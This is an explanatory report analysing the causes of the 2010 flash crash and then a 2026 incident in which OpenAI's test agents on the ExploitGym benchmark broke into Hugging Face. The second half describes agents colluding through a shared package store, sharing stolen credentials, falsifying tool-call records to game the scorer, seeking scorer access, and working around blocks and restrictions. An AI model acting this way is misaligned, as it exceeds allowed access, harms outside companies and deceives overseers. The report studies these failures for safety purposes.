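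### The afternoon of 6 May

The times below are New York times from the official report.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41–2:44 | The E-mini falls about 3%, while fast traders sell about 2,000 of the 3,300 contracts they have built up |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | Fast traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7% |
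| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses the E-mini |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and starts to rise |
| 2:45–3:00 | Many individual shares and funds keep falling, some to a cent |
| 2:51 | The sell program finishes |

The program aimed to sell contracts at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. The New York Times article copied in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010) identifies the seller as Waddell & Reed. Barclays Capital supplied the algorithm, but Waddell & Reed chose the settings.

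The volume rule creates a feedback loop, like the two booksellers' pricing rules. Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands k times before somebody keeps it. Each minute's volume then includes 0.09 × k times the previous minute's, on top of all other trading. If k is 5, total volume settles at 1 / (1 − 0.45), or about 1.8 times its level without the program. If k is 10, it settles at 10 times its level without the program, and if k is above about 11, it grows without limit. So the program could sell faster merely because other traders were passing contracts back and forth, even if nobody wanted to keep them.

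### How the investigators worked

Twelve days after the crash, the regulators published the basic facts but did not explain the cause. They knew about the large sale, but half of it had taken place while the price was rising, so they did not yet blame it for the crash.

The E-mini's records took a few weeks to collect because they all came from one exchange. The share exchanges each used their own formats, and a dedicated team needed three months to combine their records. Berman says people who supplied the data warned the SEC that nobody could reconstruct trading to the millisecond. The staff mostly worked minute by minute instead, which was enough to establish that buyers disappeared from the E-mini before they disappeared from the share market. This order rules out the shares' later collapse as the trigger.

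The full order book also showed a decline in offers to buy that traders could not easily have noticed. Offers within about 0.1 per cent of the current price stayed steady for most of the day, but the total across all prices fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to under 50,000 by mid-afternoon, 15,000 by 2:40 and about 1,000 by 2:45.

SEC staff interviewed trading firms to learn why buyers had left the share market. Many firms had programs that stopped trading automatically when prices moved too far. Staff at these firms then had to decide whether the prices were real or a data error, and many firms withdrew. Some also feared that the exchanges would cancel one half of a paired trade and leave them exposed on the other half. The rule that let exchanges cancel trades compensated some victims, but it probably also discouraged some of the buyers who could have stopped the fall.

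### Four explanations

Each explanation requires a different comparison with what happened.

| Explanation | What it blames | Comparison it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The sell program | One agent's instructions | The same afternoon, with a price or time limit in the program |
| Fast traders | A group of agents, or a market that puts no duty on them to keep buying | The same selling, with those traders absent or under such a duty |
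| Fragmentation | Market rules that let each exchange slow down alone | The same selling, with one exchange or with halts that bind them all |
| Spoofing | One agent, or a rule that lets traders cancel orders freely | The same afternoon without the fake orders |

The best evidence for blaming the sell program is an earlier sale by the same company. Within the previous year, the company had sold at least as many contracts in one day, using manual trading and algorithms that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts in that sale took more than five hours to sell. On 6 May, the program sold 75,000 in about 20 minutes, roughly 15 times as fast. But market conditions also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the program's effect. On 6 May, traders were already nervous about Greek debt, and the value of offers to buy the E-mini had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion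 before the program began.

The program also sold more during the recovery than during the fall. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes to 2:45 and the other 40,000 in the next six minutes, more than twice as fast, while the price rose. Heavy selling therefore pushed the price down when few buyers were left, but was not enough to do so by itself.

Analysts also disagree about how the program sold. The data company Nanex argued that the program never placed orders that would trade at once, and only waited for buyers to accept its price. Kirilenko and colleagues report that a 2016 working paper by Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the program's orders were market orders, which do trade at once. Berman answers critics that the program did its damage by changing how other traders behaved, so its sales need not coincide with each drop in price.

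Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before it. They classified 16 of the more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders because these accounts traded most often while holding few contracts at any time. The 16 made up about 34 per cent of trading on the earlier days and 29 per cent on 6 May. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

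The researchers then tested whether these traders had changed their behaviour during the crash. They measured how the traders' holdings moved with the price from second to second on ordinary days, and compared this with the crash. They found almost no difference while the price was falling, but the slower market makers did change their behaviour.

The fast traders could have contributed to the crash without changing their behaviour, because a habit of selling as soon as holdings reach a few thousand contracts may be harmless on most days and harmful when a much larger seller arrives. Kirilenko and colleagues made stronger claims in drafts of their paper than in the published version. In 2011, they concluded that fast traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. In 2014, they wrote that these traders contributed to it by demanding to trade ahead of others. In the published version,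 they make no causal claim from the link between prices and holdings, since each affects the other.

Judging by the official figures, the fast traders may have had a larger effect indirectly than through their own selling. They traded nearly 140,000 contracts between 2:41 and 2:44. Under the 9 per cent rule, that volume could have led the program to sell up to 12,600 more contracts, about six times the 2,000 that the fast traders sold to reduce their holdings. If so, the volume rule and the rapid trading were joint causes, and limiting either would have weakened the feedback loop.

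**Fragmentation.** Menkveld and Yueshen argue that the link between the E-mini and SPY may have broken down during the crash. Buyers in the share market would then have been unable to support the futures price. This is the only version of the fragmentation argument that could explain the first fall, because the E-mini trades on one exchange.

There is more evidence that fragmentation caused what followed. The New York Stock Exchange had a rule that slowed trading in a share when its price moved sharply, but other exchanges could continue trading it normally. CME Group, which runs the Chicago exchange, reports that New York slowed trading in Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52, after the E-mini had begun to recover. The share kept falling as orders moved to venues that may have had fewer buyers. CME Group has an interest in blaming the share markets, but other research also suggests that fragmentation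 contributed. Madhavan found in 2012 that trading was relatively fragmented in the funds whose prices reached stub quotes.

The firms the SEC interviewed said that slowdowns on the New York Stock Exchange had not stopped them from trading elsewhere. Their answers address why buyers left, but not where the remaining sell orders went, so they don't refute CME Group's account. Testing that account properly would require a record of each order's path between exchanges, and Berman says no complete record existed.

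In 2015, American authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing. A spoofer places orders he intends to cancel, to make other traders believe there is more selling or buying than there is. On 6 May 2010, Sarao's program kept large sell orders just above the market price and moved them whenever the price came close. Prosecutors said that these orders made up 20 to 29 per cent of all sell orders in the E-mini. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016.

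Navinder Sarao's guilty plea establishes that he spoofed, but it does not establish that his spoofing caused the crash. He had used the same methods on many other days without a crash, and his spoofing program was mainly active that day before the steepest fall. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2017), concluded from detailed order data that his orders were extremely unlikely to have caused the crash. The choice of records matters in such an analysis. Kirilenko and colleagues had data on every trade but not on orders that failed to trade, so their data left out successful spoofing orders, which never trade.

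### Simulating the E-mini

In 2012, Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues built a simulation of the E-mini market. Their agents place orders at random rather than trying to make a profit, but each class of agent has the speed and typical prices of a class of real traders, such as fast traders or market makers. The researchers found that the simulated price changes and volatility matched those of the real market well. When they added a large sell program, the simulated price dropped sharply, which they took as support for the official explanation.

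The result makes it more plausible that a sale of this kind can cause a crash. It doesn't show that the real crash required one, since other causes might produce the same drop in the model. The model's trader classes follow those of Kirilenko and colleagues, so the match is not independent evidence for that classification.

The model is best suited to testing the volume rule. An investigator could use it to compare how often the market crashes with the original program and with one that stops selling after a set fall in price. It is less suited to testing the five-second pause. Real traders can use a pause to check their data and reconsider, but the model's random traders can't, so a pause could help them only by giving new orders time to arrive. The model contains only the E-mini, so an investigator can't use it to test stub quotes or the rules that connect the share exchanges.

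### The ban on stub quotes

The SEC banned stub quotes in November 2010. InvestmentNews' *SEC bans stub quotes blamed for flash-crash losses* reports that market makers had to quote within 30 per cent of the best available price for shares not covered by trading halts. For shares covered by halts, the limit was 20 per cent at the start and end of the day, when the halts did not operate, and tighter in between. The SEC said that trades against stub quotes were a "significant proportion" of those at extreme prices, so the rest may have had other causes.

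The claim that a stub quote caused a trade at its price hardly needs an experiment. Suppose a share worth $40 has lost all its ordinary buyers, and someone places a market order to sell. A stub quote to buy at one cent lets the sale go through at that price, whereas without the quote the order would either wait or be filled at a better price.

The price the seller gets instead depends on the alternative rule. If offers to buy can be up to 30 per cent below the best price, a share with a best price of $40 can sell for $28. If $28 then becomes the best price, the next offer can be as low as $19.60. The ban prevents a single fall to one cent, but it doesn't bring back the buyers, and the price can still fall in smaller steps because the limit moves with it.

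### Pauses, price bands and 24 August 2015

The E-mini's price stopped falling when the exchange paused trading for five seconds, and rose soon after. The CFTC and SEC report that selling pressure eased during the pause and buying interest grew. The timing alone doesn't establish that the pause caused the recovery, because the pause only operates after the price has moved a long way, and some extreme falls would reverse without it. There was also no second E-mini market that kept trading during those five seconds, which could have shown what would have happened without the pause.

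The regulators then extended pauses to individual shares. From June 2010, exchanges halted trading in any S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, and they later added more shares and funds. Berman reports that about a dozen halts in the first few months showed how to improve the rule. He favoured price bands, which block trades outside a range but let the price recover by itself, but warned that they would treat the symptom and not necessarily the cause.

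Price bands took effect from April 2013. For most large shares, the band was 5 per cent either side of the average price over the previous five minutes, and wider near the start and end of the day. If trading stayed at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, all exchanges halted the share for five minutes. The shared rule also removed the difference between exchanges that had let trading in a share slow down in New York while its price kept falling elsewhere.

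The new system had its hardest test on Monday, 24 August 2015. After heavy falls in Asia, the Dow Jones index dropped by nearly 1,100 points within minutes of the opening. SEC staff later counted 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds, most of them in funds. The S&P 500 index was down by about 5 per cent at its lowest. Among funds that held the same shares, SPY fell by about 8 per cent and another large fund fell by 26 per cent.

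The halts probably contributed to these gaps. An arbitrageur buys an underpriced fund and sells the shares the fund holds, but can't do so safely if the fund or some of those shares may stop trading. The fund's value is also hard to calculate without reliable share prices. When a fund reopened at a poor price, the new band formed around that price, so a rapid recovery could trigger another halt. The exchanges later changed how they reopen trading after a halt.

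It is uncertain how much of the damage the halts caused. Many New York shares opened late that morning, which also made funds hard to value. Comparing halted funds with the others would exaggerate the halts' effect, because large price moves trigger halts. It would be better to compare funds whose prices barely reached the edge of the band with funds whose prices barely stayed inside it.

The pauses also differed between the two events. In 2010, one short pause applied to everyone who traded one contract, whereas in 2015, hundreds of longer pauses began and ended at different times in securities whose prices depended on each other. Berman had described a similar problem among the trading firms in 2010, when each firm's program stopped at a different moment. The relevant feature may therefore be whether linked markets pause together, and comparing markets with and without halts is too crude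 to test that.

### Causes of each part of the harm

The trades at a cent or at $100,000 can be traced most clearly to a protocol feature. When an order matched a stub quote, it could not have traded at that price without the rule that allowed such quotes. That rule does not explain why ordinary buyers had disappeared. The evidence suggests they did so because of fast-moving prices, doubts about the data and firms' uncoordinated pauses. Fragmented trading probably made some shares fall further, but nobody has measured by how much.

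The best-supported cause of the first fall, in the E-mini, is an agent's instruction to sell at a rate based on trading volume, with no price limit, in a market with few buyers. Fast traders probably amplified the fall. The exchange could have limited the rate of such sales regardless of the seller's settings, so the lack of a limit is a protocol feature that may have contributed. The evidence for this is weaker because it depends on how low the limit would have been and how other traders would have responded. Spoofing has the least support as a cause of either part of the crash, although it is the only one of the four explanations that led to a criminal conviction.

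## The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Investigators could read the reasons an agent gave for joining because the agents left a written record of their reasoning, unlike the trading programs of 2010, which left only orders and trades.

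### From a benchmark to a break-in

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden code called a flag. The agents ran in sandboxes, virtual computers without direct internet access, but they could install software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran for all of them.

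| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | An agent that has concluded its task is impossible leaves a request for help in the package store, and others reply |
| 9 July | Agents confirm that they can work out flags without solving the tasks, but expect the scorer to reject them |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face users' credentials on the public internet and shares them |
| 11 July | Agents exploit flaws in Hugging Face's data processing and run their own commands there |
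| 12 July | Agents gain administrator-level access, but many of them stop running at about 01:30 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in |

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets at Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its own side, but at first did not know which model was behind them. Details in both companies' records linked the events to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package store during its investigation.

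### Six days at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account of the attack. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, worked on the investigation with Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

They had two sets of data. The first was a copy of 1.2 million entries from the part of the package store that served as the main message board. An entry could hold only a short text, so agents split files across hundreds or thousands of entries. Reassembled, the entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The second set was about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. Many were millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long.

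On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. When they tried to trace a sample of messages to these transcripts, they found no transcript for most of the writers. OpenAI repeated the test and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity. For the third visit, it searched for any use of the main board and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had.

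That search made the record of the board nearly complete, but it left out agents that never used the board, so the data do not show the harm rate for those agents.

### Matching writers with readers

Agents posted under names they invented, and any agent could use any name. The investigators identified a message's author by searching the transcripts for the action that posted it. They found that a name usually belonged to one agent, with occasional mix-ups. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign messages cryptographically. Nineteen published keys and sent 429 signed messages, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

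To find out who read each message, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, go through each section of every transcript and list the five most important messages the agent wrote and the ten most important it read. A message counted as read only if the agent did something with it. They then matched the two lists. The result covers about 110,000 messages, more than the agents sent, probably because it includes many failed attempts to post. The model also rated, from 1 to 5, how much each message changed what its reader did.

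The investigators used this record of what agents used to trace the idea of attacking Hugging Face from agent to agent. The agent that started the board posted about a restricted Hugging Face dataset it wanted. Another agent took up the search for credentials, found some and shared them. The next morning, it made a Hugging Face server disclose files. A third agent repeated this and posted its results, and hundreds of agents then dropped other projects to join. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand took part.

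But a model produced the ratings by reading a transcript, so they don't show what an agent would have done without the message it read. The agent that found the credentials might have looked for them anyway.

### Reconstructing the times

The investigators needed times to put these events in order, but the transcripts gave only an approximate start and end for each run. Agents sometimes saw the real time in the result of a tool call, so the investigators collected these times and spaced the steps between them evenly. If an agent saw 10:00 at step 40 and 10:30 at step 100, they dated step 60 to 10:10.

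They checked the method by hiding a known time and estimating it from its neighbours. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8 per cent of estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. These tests overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and a hidden one usually has another close by.

The investigators also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. The reconstructed times were right to within seconds for the ten actions taken when the agent had seen the time, and to within a few minutes for the other ten, which fell between such moments. This is accurate enough to show that agents shared the credentials the day before the main attack, but not to show which of two agents had an idea first if they posted it a minute apart.

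### Missing and false records

To estimate how complete the transcripts were, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an AI agent search for the writer of each. It found the exact action that wrote 93 of them. For six more it found the agent, or a script that an agent had written, but not the action, and for one it found nothing. (The detailed breakdown in the report adds up to 101, so one of the smaller counts is probably wrong.)

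METR concludes that the agents in the dataset wrote well over 95 per cent of the messages and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90 per cent of the activity on the board. A sample of 100 can't quite establish either figure, because the 95 per cent interval runs from about 95 to almost 100 per cent for the first and from about 86 to 97 per cent for the second. A separate estimate that 3 to 4 per cent of activity was lost when sandboxes reset supports the second figure. Neither test covers unrecorded channels, and agents also passed files to each other through outside services.

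Some of the surviving records are false. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, an agent had falsified the recorded result of a tool call. The falsifications were aimed at the automated scorer, and the investigators saw little evidence that any were aimed at people. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, but their search missed other cases, including one by the agent that started the board. A more ambitious falsification might leave no trace. METR thinks it unlikely that one occurred, because it would expect to see attempts of middling skill as well, and it found none.

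The investigators could not read so much text themselves, so they left most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data when drawing a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest on an internal research model. The investigators did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they aren't confident they would have. The counts based on text searches and cross-checks are therefore more reliable than the summaries of agents' motives.

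### The dispute over access

OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. At OpenAI's request, these included whether the nature of the benchmark had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its response, so investigators could fault the tasks but could not formally assess the controls around the package store.

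The excluded questions were important. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On 27 June, for instance, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run using the package store as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run.

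OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and it limited word-for-word quotations of agents' reasoning to thirty. On 3 August, the investigators proposed a broader set of data, but OpenAI chose to keep the existing set because collecting more would take much longer. It supplied the fuller set only after the second draft listed the missing data as a limitation.

The strongest criticism comes from METR itself. It depends on good relations with AI companies, and it writes that it was aware its conduct might discourage them from inviting outsiders in future. These considerations affected "judgment calls" during drafting and redaction. METR still stands by its conclusions, and states that OpenAI removed nothing important without a note saying so. It took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior,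 reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by Redwood's member of the team, calls the exercise an excellent precedent.

The defence is convincing for what the report includes, because the investigators published their tests and doubts. It is weaker for the report's omissions, because readers can't tell which judgement calls would otherwise have gone differently.

### A package store without walls between users

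The permissions for installing packages were enough to start the board, because they let an agent leave a note in the store that every other agent could read. The suspected protocol feature is that the store did not separate its users. The natural comparison is with a store in which no agent can see what another has written.

OpenAI adds that agents had been leaving each other notes there since May, during training, and that many workloads shared one set of credentials by design. After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the store, removed the shared credentials from new workloads and blocked some known weaknesses. The rebuild also erased the board, but agents had a new one by 8 July, a day after testing resumed. This unplanned before-and-after comparison suggests that the board did not depend on the shared credentials.

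The store's second weakness was that agents could make it send requests to the internet for them. Separating its users might have left that route open. On 13 May, one agent in training, which had approved internet access, used an exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a file. OpenAI's account doesn't mention help from other agents. Internet access may therefore be enough for a small misuse of credentials, while the board may explain how hundreds of agents came to take part.

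A simulation could distinguish the effects of the two weaknesses by running four versions of the test environment, each with a shared or separate store and an open or closed internet route. Each version would need an imitation of Hugging Face for the agents to attack. Replaying the incident from 11 July wouldn't work, because by then the agents' histories were full of each other's messages.

Even that simulation would measure only the store's effect during testing. The research model was in training while the earlier board existed, and OpenAI found that serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data, rose sharply over one of the training runs that contributed to the model. The shared store may have helped to produce agents that look for unauthorised ways to communicate. Testing this would require training a model without a shared store.

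### Tasks that no model had solved

METR found that the agents on the board usually had an impossible task, meaning one where the specified weakness can't yield the flag. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of tasks are impossible. OpenAI reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. OpenAI's figure may be lower because its scorer checked only the flag, so a model could get credit for an impossible task by obtaining the flag another way.

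Those 198 tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Counting each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. But an agent stops working once it solves its task, so agents with unsolved tasks have longer to discover the board. OpenAI also found that agents took part more often when it allowed them more reasoning. Agents could have taken part because their tasks were impossible, because their runs were long, or both.

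OpenAI could separate them by repeating the launch with the 198 tasks removed, and again with the tasks kept but a strict limit on the length of each run. A third version could let agents report that a task is impossible and stop without a penalty. This change is a protocol rule, and it would keep hard tasks in the benchmark.

The scoring rule may also have contributed to the attack. The instructions told agents that they would fail if they used any other weakness, and agents that had read the ExploitGym paper expected the scorer to check, but it did not. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that many continued the attack although they had found the correct flag days earlier. An AI classifier judged that 97 of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour wanted information about the scorer or access to it, though METR had no time to check these labels closely.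 If the agents had known that the scorer did not check for other weaknesses, many might have submitted the flag and stopped. They would still have cheated on the test, but they would have had less reason to attack another company.

### Tens of thousands of agents at once

OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents from 7 July. If that means 20,000 or more, at most 6 per cent used the main board. A large launch can matter even when most agents behave as intended, because a single agent can start a board that every other agent can then join.

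Suppose one agent in 5,000 would start a board. If 10,000 agents run in one shared environment, there is an 86 per cent chance that at least one of them will start a board open to all 10,000. If the same agents run in 100 separate environments of 100, two boards will appear on average, but each can reach at most 100 agents.

The transcripts are consistent with this account. Participation grew as new batches started on 10 and 11 July. Some agents deliberately ruined their own chances in order to gather information for the others, which a lone agent would have no reason to do. Activity on the board fell sharply when many agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, including all eleven that an AI classifier had identified as the main coordinators. But by then the attack had also found nothing useful about the scorer, so the loss of agents may not be the only reason for the drop.

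Launching agents one after another does not prevent them from cooperating if the store keeps their notes. According to OpenAI's report, on 19 July agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access.

The right test compares whole launches, some in one large environment and some in many small ones, with the same total number of agents and the store cleared before each launch. Agents in the same environment affect one another, so each environment counts as only one observation, which makes the test expensive.

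### The evaluation OpenAI ran afterwards

OpenAI's report comes closest to a re-run with a new evaluation, built on ExploitGym, that measures how readily a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, this tendency could fall to less than 1 per cent of its original level when the model ran with the software and standing instructions of OpenAI's commercial products.

If both rates held for the July incident, the probability of necessity for the lighter test set-up would be at least 0.99, but there are good reasons not to apply that figure to the incident. OpenAI does not report the number of runs, changed the software and the instructions together, and describes how far the tendency "can" drop, which may be the best result rather than the average. It also does not report varying the store, the tasks or the number of agents.

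OpenAI also ran an automatic reviewer over recorded runs from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This shows that the reviewer can recognise such actions, but it doesn't show what the agents would have done after being stopped. When Hugging Face rejected some of the agents as bots in July, they looked for ways around the block.

An outsider can't replay the incident, because OpenAI has encrypted the research model and restricted access to it. METR could not query it either. It would be easier to use existing records to compare the share of each model's agents that joined the attack. Agents on both models ran ExploitGym with the same package store, so this comparison would give a first idea of how much the attack depended on the model. It would require the number of agents launched on each model, but OpenAI removed details of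 the launches from METR's report.

### A reconstruction from outside

collusion.wiki investigated a different group of agents with no help from OpenAI. It collected about 18,000 posts that agents had left on public websites, mostly an old German-language wiki, in May and June 2026. The agents had to answer timed rounds of questions by looking things up, and OpenAI apparently meant them to read the internet but not write to it. They used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions.

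The investigators restored deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, which keeps only edits of more than 64 characters. They attribute the posts to OpenAI's agents because many of the agents' self-chosen names refer to the company, and because 98.5 per cent of about 17,000 edits came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI uses. Visitors from addresses registered to OpenAI also appeared on 21 June, and the posts nearly stopped the next day. Together, this evidence makes the attribution likely, though each piece could have another explanation.

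Anyone can download these data and check the analysis, which isn't possible with METR's transcripts. But the data don't include the agents' reasoning, so nobody can tell whether an agent that fetched a page used what it found there, or whether the task was part of training or a test.

The wiki still provides evidence about the July incident, because its agents built a message board outside the package store while working on tasks that don't appear to have been impossible. Separating the store's users or removing the unsolved tasks might therefore not have prevented a message board. Many of the wiki's agents had the same questions as others, so they had answers worth sharing, and some ExploitGym agents likewise teamed up with others that had the same task. Giving each agent a different task is therefore also worth testing.

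The way OpenAI trains its models could also have caused both cases. METR mentions reports of similar boards among other companies' agents, so the tendency is probably not unique to OpenAI's models. Running several developers' models in the same environment, with the same tasks and shared store, would show how much the tendency varies between them.
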